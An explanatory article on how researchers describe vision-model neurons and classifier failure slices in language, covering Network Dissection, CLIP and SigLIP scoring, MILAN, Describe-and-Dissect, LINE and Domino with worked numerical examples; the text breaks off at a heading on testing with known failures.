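# Describing vision-model neurons and failures in free-form language

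## Units, failure slices and concept lists

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as a breed of dog, a type of room, or whether an X-ray shows a disease. It computes the label using layers of simple elements called neurons, often thousands of them. Their settings come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody writes down what each neuron is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards, in part by giving a neuron a label, which is a word or phrase for the kind of picture that makes it respond. Other researchers look for groups of pictures on which a classifier does badly and give each group a name.

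For several years, neuron labels came from lists that researchers wrote in advance, and people named groups of failures by looking through the images. Vision-language models now do much of this work, and some write whole phrases instead of choosing from a list.

### Units and exemplars

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per image, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts as units single neurons, the channels of convolutional networks, directions in a layer's activation space (weighted sums of many neurons) and the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-code a layer's activations so that few features are active at once. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image, so a channel produces a grid of values, one per region. Researchers reduce this grid to a single number by taking its average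 or maximum. Averaging loses some information, because a small object that strongly activates one corner of the grid can have the same average as a texture that weakly activates all of it.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a set of images, called the probing set, through the network and record the unit's activation on each one. The images, or image regions, with the highest activations are the unit's exemplars. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the labelling method MILAN, represents each unit by 15 exemplar images, each with a mask marking the region where the unit was active. Exemplars are convenient because a person can look at 15 pictures and say what they have in common, but they are a small sample. If a unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, its top 15 images may include only one of them.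 Researchers also can't detect a response to something that is missing from the probing set.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a design that many later methods extend or challenge. They started with the words, merging five existing image collections in which people had outlined and named things, mostly pixel by pixel. The merged dataset, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), has labels for colours, textures, materials, object parts, whole objects and scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same work, counts 1,197 labels, each an English word with at least ten sample images.

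The procedure runs on any convolutional network without further training. For each unit, it collects the activations at every position of every Broden image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. It then stretches the unit's coarse grid to the size of the picture and marks every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's active region. For each concept in turn, it compares the active region with the region that carries the concept's label, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

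$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the active region of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions and the denominator is the number in either, so the score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Bau and colleagues treat a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the highest-scoring one.

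The MILAN paper describes a unit in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals but not on other grass. Suppose a concept list contains "grass" and "cow" but not grass near animals. Say the unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels, of which 900 lie on grass and 50 on cows, and the dataset has 8,000 grass pixels and 2,000 cow pixels. The score for "grass" is 900 / (1,000 + 8,000 − 900), or 0.11, and the score for "cow" is 50 / (1,000 + 2,000 − 50), or 0.017. The unit gets the label "grass", with a score almost three times the cut-off, although it is inactive on 7,100 of the 8,000 grass pixels.

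The method can only return the best entry on its list. *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating textual descriptions of neurons, writes the procedure as a maximum over a fixed concept set and names the restriction to that set as a limitation. The cut-off prevents some poor labels. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit whose concept is missing from Broden will not score well, so some of these units get no label. Others pass with the closest available word, as the grass unit does. Even when a unit passes, people may disagree with its label. Human annotators wrote "windows" for one unit that the method labelled with the texture "chequered", and "horizontal lines" for another that it labelled "crosswalk".

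Bau and colleagues also asked human raters to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 images with the active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison included only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to Broden's colour and texture words, which were adequate for only a minority of those units.

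Another experiment in the same paper bears on whether single units deserve names. The team applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, which keeps all the layer's information but spreads it over new directions. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Individual units seem to match nameable concepts more often than arbitrary mixtures of units do.

The label that best matches a unit can still be a poor match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and given without justification, and that even the best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only 30%. Longer labels have not improved the match much. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, match units with logical combinations of up to three concepts,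 such as "(cat and white) or dog". With human-drawn regions, the average IoU ranges from 0.22 for a unit's weakest activations to 0.07 for its strongest.

### How an image-text model scores a phrase

Extending Broden means paying people to outline more things, and image-text models remove most of that cost. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known of these models, CLIP, on 400 million images paired with their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector moves closer in direction to that of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity,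 which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

After training, a user can score any phrase against any image by encoding both and taking the cosine. To choose among candidate phrases, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned scale $s$ and applies a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(t_j\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(x,t_j)\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(s\cos(x,t_l)\big)}$$

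The probability of a phrase therefore depends on the other phrases in the list. If CLIP is given only "lamp" and "bridge" for a photograph of a dog, one of them must get a probability of at least half. Network Dissection similarly forces a choice among the concepts in its list.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, changed the training task. Their model, SigLIP, treats every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, match or no match, and passes the scaled cosine plus a learned offset $b$ through a sigmoid function:

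$$p(\text{match}\mid x,t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s\cos(x,t)+b)\big)}$$

SigLIP can give both "lamp" and "bridge" scores near zero, and both "dog" and "animal" high scores. This suits the description of units, where several phrases may be true of an image at once. The advantage is lost when the scores are put through a softmax over the candidates, because each result then depends on the other candidates again. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that this is typical when SigLIP is used for classification.

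The wording of a phrase also affects how well a model matches it to images. Radford and colleagues note that a text encoder given only the word "crane" can't tell whether it means the bird or the machine. Putting class names in sentences like "A photo of a dog." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3%. The 2021 model was also weak at counting objects and recognising German traffic signs. A labelling method that relies on such a model to identify what an image contains inherits these weaknesses as well as its vocabulary.

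### What "open-vocabulary" can mean

Researchers use "open-vocabulary", "open-ended" and "unrestricted" for procedures that work without hand-outlined image regions and use a describer, a model separate from the network under study that chooses or writes the text. The procedures otherwise have little in common. They differ in where the text comes from and what happens to it afterwards.

In retrieval, the describer picks the best entry from a list. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) describe concepts as "open-ended" and "unrestricted", but by default their method chooses from the 20,000 most common English words, using CLIP to determine which images show which concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin likewise call their framework "open vocabulary", but the user supplies the concepts, and a segmentation model then finds the matching regions. Such lists are easy to lengthen or replace, which is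 an advantage over Broden, but a unit whose concept is missing from the list still has the same problem as the grass unit.

In generation, the describer writes its own text. MILAN does this with a captioning model trained on some 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units. It then ranks the candidate captions, but the model wrote them for that specific unit, so a phrase like "splashes of water" can appear without anyone having thought of it beforehand.

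Other methods treat the text they generate as a hypothesis about the unit, test it on new images, and can reject or revise it. For example, an image generator can make images from the description, and the unit should respond more strongly to these than to other images if the description is accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues list a 2024 multimodal agent by Shaham and colleagues among the work that evaluates descriptions on generated images.

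### Scoring a description

Whatever its origin, a description becomes measurable once it is written as numbers. Take one unit and a probing set of $n$ images. The activation vector $a$ holds the unit's activation on each image. The concept vector $c$ holds, for the same images in the same order, whether the description is true of each: 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability in between. Human raters, an existing dataset or a model such as SigLIP can supply these entries. The basic score is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors,

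$$r=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where the bars denote means and the sigmas standard deviations. It reaches 1 when activation rises exactly in step with the description, and lies near 0 when the two have no linear relation.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate such scores with six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a unit that is active only on the three pets, so that $a$ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The description "pet" has the same vector and a correlation of 1. "Dog" misses the cat and gets 0.71, while "cat" misses both dogs and gets 0.45. "Animal" is true of every picture, so its vector does not vary and the correlation is undefined. Adding a picture of a car, on which the unit is inactive, gives "animal" a correlation of 0.35. Correlation penalises both descriptions that are too narrow and descriptions that are too broad, which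 several other common scores do not.

### Failure slices

A slice is a group of images that share an attribute, such as photographs taken at night. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper that introduced a method for finding and naming slices, also give a formal condition for failure. Let $S=1$ for images in the slice and $S=0$ for the rest, and let $\ell$ be a measure of performance such as accuracy. The model fails on the slice if

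$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid S=1]<\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid S=0]-\epsilon$$

for a margin $\epsilon$ that depends on the application. For the models they trained, the team used accuracy with a margin of 10. A classifier that is right on 91% of images outside a slice and 78% inside it fails by this standard, while one that manages 84% inside does not.

In their leading example, classifiers that look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube doctors insert as treatment. The classifiers often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. "Patients without chest drains" is a useful slice because a physician understands it immediately. Such slices are coherent, meaning that a person can cover all their images with one description. An arbitrary collection of misclassified images would also satisfy the inequality, but a physician would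 learn nothing from it.

### Faithful descriptions

A description is faithful if it correctly predicts the unit's activations, or the model's errors, on images that the describer did not use to write it. Testing on new images guards against descriptions that fit the exemplars by luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a neuron in a chest X-ray model is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to markings specific to one hospital. If that hospital's X-rays also happen to show the most opaque lungs, the exemplars will fit the wrong label, but X-rays from other hospitals would reveal the error.

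Yan and colleagues also bound how far a score on the probing set can differ from the score on all images of the same kind. For plain accuracy, with $N$ randomly drawn images and $K$ candidate descriptions, every estimate lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/2N}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that is 0.023 for a list of Broden's length and 0.026 for 20,000 words, so lengthening the list loosens the bound only slightly. Under IoU, the bound is much looser for rare concepts, because only the images on which the unit is active or the concept is present count towards the sample. The guarantee also assumes a finite set of candidates, so a description generated in free-form language needs its own check on new images.

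A faithful description of a slice must fit the images in it and also correctly describe where the model fails. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret the output of slice-finding tools, found that a description can match most images in a slice without the model underperforming on all images that match the description.

Faithfulness in this sense concerns what makes a unit fire, not how the unit affects the network's output. A unit may respond consistently to grass near animals while later layers ignore it. Testing for this requires an intervention, such as switching the unit off and checking whether the predictions change. Oikarinen and colleagues confine their framework to descriptions of what activates a unit, which they say make up the majority. The MILAN paper notes that exemplar regions do not fully characterise a neuron's function in the wider network,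 and the 2023 critique of Network Dissection raises the same problem with that method's labels.

A method with a fixed concept list labels the grass unit "grass", and anyone with the labelled images can measure how wrong that is. A free-form method might return "grass near animals", but it might equally return "cattle grazing in a sunlit meadow", which sounds more exact but may predict the unit's activations no better than "grass" does. Do free-form descriptions overcome the limits of fixed concept lists, or does their fluency hide mismatches with the network?

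## The case for generated descriptions of neurons

Some researchers think that no list of words, however long, can cover every concept a network has learned. Training keeps whatever features help with the task, whether or not they match an English word. These researchers conclude that a method should generate a description for each unit instead of choosing one from a predefined list.

The people who annotated units for MILAN looked at the image regions that activated each unit and wrote phrases such as "two of the same object next to each other", "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" and "bus ceilings". A list of single words can't include any of these. A list of phrases could, but it couldn't include every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words yields 8 trillion three-word strings. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* adds that researchers who fix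 the labels in advance can't discover behaviour they did not expect. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, see the problem especially in a network's intermediate layers, where units often respond to something that no single word covers.

Some evidence suggests that networks depend on such units. The MILAN paper labelled every unit in an ImageNet classifier and then deleted units 2% at a time. Accuracy fell faster when units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions were deleted first than when units with noun-heavy descriptions were deleted first or the order was random. Prepositions express relations, such as "on top of", that a list of objects can't. But adjective-heavy descriptions were most common in the early layers, whose output every later layer uses, so the position of these units may explain part of the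 drop in accuracy.

### MILAN: a captioner trained on people's descriptions

MILAN stands for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons". To build it, the team took units from seven vision networks, including classifiers and image generators, and showed each unit's exemplars to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers summarised everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, which took about 30 seconds. Existing caption collections were unsuitable because each caption describes one whole scene, not what regions of several pictures have in common.

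The team then trained two models on these sentences. The captioner receives a unit's exemplars and writes a phrase word by word. It estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person looking at exemplars $E$ would write description $d$. The second model learns from the text of the annotations alone. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

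$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

The first term rewards text that suits the exemplars. On its own it would favour bland labels, because "objects" is a safe thing to write about almost any set of pictures. The second term removes that advantage by subtracting a phrase's general popularity. Subtracting all of it causes a new problem, since it also penalises common words such as "the" and produces broken phrases. MILAN therefore subtracts only a fraction $\lambda$, set at 0.2:

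$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

In an invented example, the captioner gives "objects" a probability of 0.05 and "splashes of water" 0.02 for one unit. Across all units, people write "objects" 4% of the time and "splashes of water" 0.01% of the time. The first term alone would select "objects". With the full subtraction, "splashes of water" scores 5.30 and "objects" 0.22, in natural logarithms. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, "splashes of water" still scores higher, but the gap narrows to −2.07 against −2.35. At this setting, a phrase that is 400 times rarer than its rival can be up to 3.3 times less probable given the exemplars and still score higher.

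MILAN searches fewer descriptions than its formula suggests. It first collects 50 captions that have high probability under the captioner and then re-ranks them, so it never scores a good phrase that the captioner gives a low probability. In tests on units withheld from training, MILAN's descriptions contained only 1,002 different words, fewer than the number of labels in Broden. The human annotators used about 4,600. MILAN's advantage over Broden seems to come from combining words rather than from a larger vocabulary.

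The team checked the labels against human annotations for networks that MILAN had not trained on, using BERTScore, which compares two texts by the meaning of their words, so near-synonyms count as partial matches. On four classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, the captioner without the second term 0.27 to 0.34, and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN's scores were higher than the annotators' average agreement with one another on the same networks, which was 0.17 to 0.27.

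A model that writes what a typical annotator would write can agree with people more than they agree with each other, but the typical answer may be vague. Bai and colleagues took 103 units whose annotations were fairly consistent and labelled them all "depictions". On average, this constant label matched the annotations better than the labels from MILAN, CLIP-Dissect or their own method, on all three measures of text similarity they tried. MILAN's formula penalises bland labels, but the annotations vary so much that bland labels can still score well against them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents its comparison with human annotations as a sanity check and puts more weight on what people can do with the labels.

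One of these uses was an audit of classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. The team used MILAN to label units in 12 of these models and the same units in models trained on ordinary ImageNet. All the exemplars were unblurred. The team then searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth" and inspected every match by eye. They found 213 face-selective units in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred images, a reduction of one third. Several of the remaining units appeared to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. A concept list containing "face" would have allowed a similar search, so the audit is better evidence that unit labels are useful than that they have to be generated. The counts omit any face-selective unit that MILAN described in other words.

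Another experiment tested whether the labels could help repair a model. The team trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training pictures. Its accuracy was 69.9% on pictures without misleading text, but 58.8% on pictures with a random class name in the corner. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units the team examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, or by 3.1 when the team chose the number of deletions without using those pictures. Deleting units without regard to their labels gained less than one point, which suggests that in this case the labels did identify units that affected the output.

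MILAN is weaker on material unlike its training data. It described brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and a unit that annotators had labelled "sea life" as "similar color patterns".

### Describe-and-Dissect: captions merged and then tested

Bai and colleagues attribute MILAN's inconsistency to its small training set. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses existing general-purpose models trained on far more data, and it needs no annotations of units.

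The method first crops the images that activate a unit most. For each image, an algorithm finds the threshold that best separates the strongly active part of the activation grid from the rest, draws boxes around the active parts and cuts out the largest. The method then adds these crops to the probing set alongside the whole images. Bai and colleagues keep both because crops alone can mislead the captioner. For one unit in an early layer, the crops led only to "blue", while the whole images led to "aquatic". They consider "aquatic" an improvement, but a unit so early in a network processes only a small patch of the picture at a time, so "blue" may be more accurate.

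BLIP, an image-captioning model, then writes a caption for each of the most activating images and crops. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, removes unnecessary detail from the captions and produces five candidate labels of one to five words each. It is instructed to cover most, but not necessarily all, of the similarities between the captions. One worked example in the prompt has four captions about textured backgrounds and one about a windmill, and the answer given is "multicolored textiles".

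All five candidates come from the exemplars, so they could all describe something that only accompanies the unit's real concept in the probing set, such as the water around sharks. To choose among them, the method uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make ten new pictures of each candidate. It runs all 50 through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. For each candidate, it squares the five best ranks and averages the squares, and the lowest average is best. Squaring gives poor ranks more weight. A candidate with ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 has a better average rank than one with 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, but it loses because its average square is 86 rather than 51. The best candidate then gets four points and the worst gets none. The method multiplies these points by the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's pictures and the original exemplars.

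Human raters scored the labels 3.84 out of 5 on average without this selection step and 3.97 with it. For one unit, the step replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". The gain may look small because raters judge a label against the exemplars, while the generated images are meant to show whether it holds for other pictures. In a larger crowdsourced comparison, raters preferred the method's labels to those of three other methods for about half the units.

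Bai and colleagues also tested whether the method needs free text. They replaced BLIP with CLIP, which picked a word for each image from a list of 20,000, and left the rest of the method unchanged. They measured the difference only on the classifier's last layer, where generated text has least to offer because each unit stands for one class and the class name is the correct label. The labels were about equally similar to the class names in both versions, scoring 0.459 with BLIP and 0.447 with the list on one measure. They report that the list limited the method much more in intermediate layers, where single words failed to capture what the exemplars had in common, but they support this only with individual examples. This pattern fits the argument for generation, which concerns concepts without a name of their own.

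The method consists of separate models, so its developers expect it to improve as better ones appear, but the substitutions they tried gave mixed results. Using GPT-4 Turbo as the language model raised the labels' similarity to the class names from 0.14 to 0.45 on 26 last-layer units. Those units may have been unusually hard for the standard version, which scores 0.46 over all 1,000 units in that layer. BLIP-2, a newer captioner than BLIP, produced similar labels overall, but in some early layers it missed simple patterns that BLIP had identified.

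### LINE: proposing, drawing and scoring

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) doubt that cropping is a sound basis for describing units, because crops often show something unrecognisable and the captioner then uses a broad phrase such as "various perched creatures". Their method, *LINE*, gives the language model a list of concepts, each scored by how strongly it activates the unit, without any images or captions.

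LINE starts its scoreboard with ten of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. To choose them, it runs 50 photographs of each class through the network and keeps the five classes with the highest average activation, plus five random ones to add variety to the search. It then scores all ten again on generated images, so that their scores can be compared with those of later proposals.

Each round has four steps. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of it with varying camera angles and lighting. The network processes the pictures, and the concept's score is the unit's mean activation on them:

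$$s_t=\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}a$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of activations on the pictures of concept $t$. LINE adds the new concept and its score to the scoreboard and begins the next round. After ten rounds, the language model receives the three highest-scoring concepts and proposes a label for what they share. LINE scores this label in the same way and returns the highest-scoring concept on the scoreboard.

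The prompt includes examples of the reasoning the language model should follow. In one, the top concepts are a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian, and the answer is "polka dots", which is not in the list but can be inferred from the scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues present the loop as simpler and easier to inspect than agents such as MAIA, which have a wider choice of tools.

They give a full record for unit 1255 of a network that classifies scenes. Its scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35. Below these were concepts with little to do with exercise, from "leonberg" (a dog breed) at 0.27 down to "chocolate sauce" at 0.06. The search then went as follows:

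| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The language model first looked for what pool tables and gym equipment have in common and proposed "flat surface", which hardly activated the unit. In the third round it switched to the use of weights and proposed "weightlifting", which scored well above every starting concept and every later one. Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts from the starting board, which Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They also note that the search concentrated on weightlifting and neglected other things the unit might respond to. "Weightlifting"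 does not explain why pool tables activate the unit more than dumbbells do. The unit might respond to rooms for indoor recreation, which would cover both, but LINE never tested that concept. The one concept it proposed that combined the two, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "pool table" alone.

### How often the new label wins

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE on 100 units from each of six networks. On average, the language model proposed the winning label for 25% of units, and the rest were labeled with one of the class names. They also report in their introduction that LINE finds "up to 44%" new concepts, which appears to be the highest share for any one network. When they cut the pool of starting concepts to a fraction of the class names, the share rose as high as 58%, so the loop can partly make up for a poor starting list. Ten rounds may be too few, because in a longer run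 on two networks the search kept finding better labels at a steady rate until about the fifteenth round.

These shares measure what is missing from ImageNet's 1,000 class names, a list that doesn't represent lists in general well. It includes the leonberg, a dog breed, but not weightlifting, an ordinary word that a longer list could easily include. We therefore can't infer from the 25% how often a list of 20,000 words would fall short.

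A new label isn't always much better. For one unit in a scene classifier, LINE returned "marsh bird species" with a score of 2.27, while "dowitcher", a wading bird that is among the ImageNet classes, scored 2.24. INVERT, which chooses labels from a list, labelled the same unit "shorebird", and this did as well as LINE's label on the paper's benchmark. A gap of 0.03 between averages of five pictures could be chance. Because LINE returns the phrase with the highest of many such averages, it will sometimes pick one whose five pictures happened to suit the unit. The jump from 0.88 to 1.46 for "weightlifting" is harder to attribute to chance.

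### Removing the named object

If a label is right, removing the named thing from a picture should reduce the unit's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by telling an image-editing model to remove the labeled concept from photographs of scenes, then comparing the unit's activation before and after. When the editor removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding units dropped almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of a third unit.

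This test gives more direct evidence than a match between a label and some exemplars, because only the named object is supposed to change. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or altered unrelated features. For one unit, activation rose in one of six edited pictures. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution, which Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect can lower activation by itself. They say that a person still has to inspect the edits, and that a test might fail because the label is wrong or because the edited picture is flawed.

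The choice of units further limits the result, because the team edited pictures only for units that were already strongly associated with their labels. They report no average drop in activation and describe no control in which the editor removes some other object of similar size. Even a perfect edit would confirm only that the unit depends on the edited part of the picture. Removing a steam train also removes a vehicle, a large dark object and probably some smoke, so the same drop in activation would support any of those labels. Finding out which phrase describes the unit best would require a different test.

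### What the argument assumes

LINE makes the most persuasive case for generated descriptions. It starts with the best entries from a list of concepts, gives a language model ten chances to find something better, and returns whatever scores highest. By its own score, the final label can therefore never be worse than the listed concepts it started with. It can also find a better description when the list lacks the right word, which a method confined to the list cannot do.

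The guarantee applies only to the score that LINE maximises. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well labels correlate with the unit's activations over a whole dataset, and found that the best starting concept sometimes did better on this score than the final label. A high mean activation on pictures of weightlifting shows that weightlifting activates the unit, but it doesn't show that few other things do.

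MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect also rely on a unit's exemplars representing what it does in practice. This can go wrong, as in a network that classifies land cover from satellite images. Bai and colleagues labelled its units using a probing set that mixed satellite images with ordinary photographs. "Fishing" was the most common concept in the last block of layers, covering 42% of the units there. Deleting all of those units did not change the accuracy for any of the ten land-cover classes. The likely explanation is that the units hardly respond to satellite images and that their exemplars were ordinary photographs. "Fishing" could describe those exemplars accurately and still be irrelevant to the network's task. LINE depends less on exemplars, but it also takes its starting concepts from ImageNet photographs, whatever the network was trained to do.

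Describe-and-Dissect and LINE rely on image generators as well. Both methods assume that the generated image shows what the phrase means, and that the network responds to it as it would to a photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that with abstract phrases such as "weighted axis", the camera angle and lighting in the prompt often overshadowed the concept. They warn that generators and language models may be inadequate in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging.

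A generator can also turn a meaningless phrase into pictures that activate the unit strongly. For one unit in DINOv3, a network trained without class labels, two list-based methods chose "elk" and "antelope", while LINE returned "longhorned vehicle". A picture generated from that phrase had a 95% chance of activating the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph, but the label wouldn't make a reader think of an antelope.

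## The case for naming failure slices with image-text models

Researchers can study any neuron in a network directly, but they have to find a failure slice before they can describe it. Some researchers think an image-text model can help them both find and describe slices. Pictures with similar content lie close together in the model's shared space for images and text, so errors with a common cause should form a group, and a phrase that describes the group should lie nearby. If this works, people can discover failures that nobody thought to label.

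Classifiers that rely on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs show why naming failure slices would be useful. According to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs in its data show a drain. Overall results can therefore look good even though the classifier fails on patients without a drain.

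Many datasets record a patient's sex but not whether a chest drain is visible, so someone who checks only the recorded attributes may find a performance gap and miss its cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in how well classifiers detect collapsed lungs. The gap was significant when drains appeared in their natural proportions, which vary by sex, but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain. They concluded that drains cause a large part of the gap.

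### How Domino finds a slice

Domino, the 2022 method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, starts by turning each image in a validation set into a vector, using CLIP for everyday photographs. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the team trained similar models on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They did the same with recordings of brain activity and neurologists' reports. Domino also needs each image's correct label and the classifier's prediction, but nothing from inside the classifier, so it works on models that users can reach only through an online service.

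Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own region of the vector space, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. Domino looks for the groups that make the data most probable by maximising the log-likelihood

$$L=\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_g w_g\,p_g(z_i)\,\big[q_g(y_i)\,r_g(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. For each group $g$, $w_g$ is the group's share of all images, and $p_g$ measures how well the image's vector fits the group. $q_g$ and $r_g$ measure how common the image's correct label and the prediction are in the group, respectively. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and using these estimates to update the groups.

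The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight Domino gives to the labels and predictions relative to the content of the image. If $\gamma$ is 0, Domino groups images by content alone. A high value gives groups with more errors, but their images may have less in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10 and advise users to lower it when the slices seem incoherent.

Suppose a classifier predicts "healthy" for an X-ray of a collapsed lung. The X-ray could belong to either of two equally large groups of collapsed lungs, one that the classifier mostly detects and one that it mostly misses. Its vector fits the detected group 1,000 times better, but the classifier predicts "healthy" for 5% of that group and 90% of the missed group, a ratio of 18. With $\gamma$ at 1, the X-ray is still about 56 times more likely to belong to the detected group. With $\gamma$ at 10, the ratio becomes $18^{10}$,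 or about 3.6 trillion, and the X-ray joins the missed group. At this setting, the kind of error largely determines which images are grouped together, and the vectors mainly subdivide errors of the same kind.

Domino's starting point has a similar effect. Each group begins with images that nearly all come from one cell of the confusion matrix, a table that counts images by correct label and predicted label. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted 25 groups and kept those in which the labels and predictions differed most. To measure this, they took the difference between each class's share of the labels and its share of the predictions, then added up these differences. If 90% of a group's X-rays are labeled as showing a collapsed lung but the classifier predicts one in only 20%, the two classes each differ by 0.7, for a total of 1.4 out of a possible 2.

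### How Domino names a slice

To describe a slice, Domino averages the vectors of its images. The phrase closest to this average would usually be the name of the class, since a slice of dog pictures contains mostly dogs. Domino therefore subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class and picks the phrase $t$ that best matches the remainder:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_{t}\; t^{\top}\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\big)$$

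Suppose a space has only two dimensions, with "dog" at (1, 0) and "snow" at (0, 1). A slice of dogs in snow has the average (0.8, 0.5), and dogs in general have the average (0.8, 0.1). With the slice's average alone, "dog" scores 0.8 and "snow" scores 0.5. Subtracting the average for dogs in general leaves (0, 0.4), so "dog" scores 0 and "snow" scores highest, at 0.4.

The same arithmetic works less well for a slice defined by something missing. If the second dimension stands for chest drains, patients without drains have a lower value on it than collapsed-lung patients in general, so the remainder points away from "chest drain" and that phrase gets a negative score. Domino can name the slice only if its collection includes a phrase that points the other way, such as "no chest tube", and the text encoder places that phrase correctly.

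Eyuboglu and colleagues call the output natural language descriptions, but Domino retrieves them from a collection prepared in advance. For ImageNet, the team put "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a language model filled the blanks in 30 sentence templates to produce 100,000 phrases, and the team kept the 10,000 with the highest probability under the model. The medical collections came from physicians' reports, with 159,830 entries for X-rays and 41,258 for brain recordings.

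A sentence from a report can sound like a doctor's description of the slice, although the doctor wrote it about another patient. The collection may also lack a phrase for the failure, just as a list of neuron labels may.

### A test with known failures

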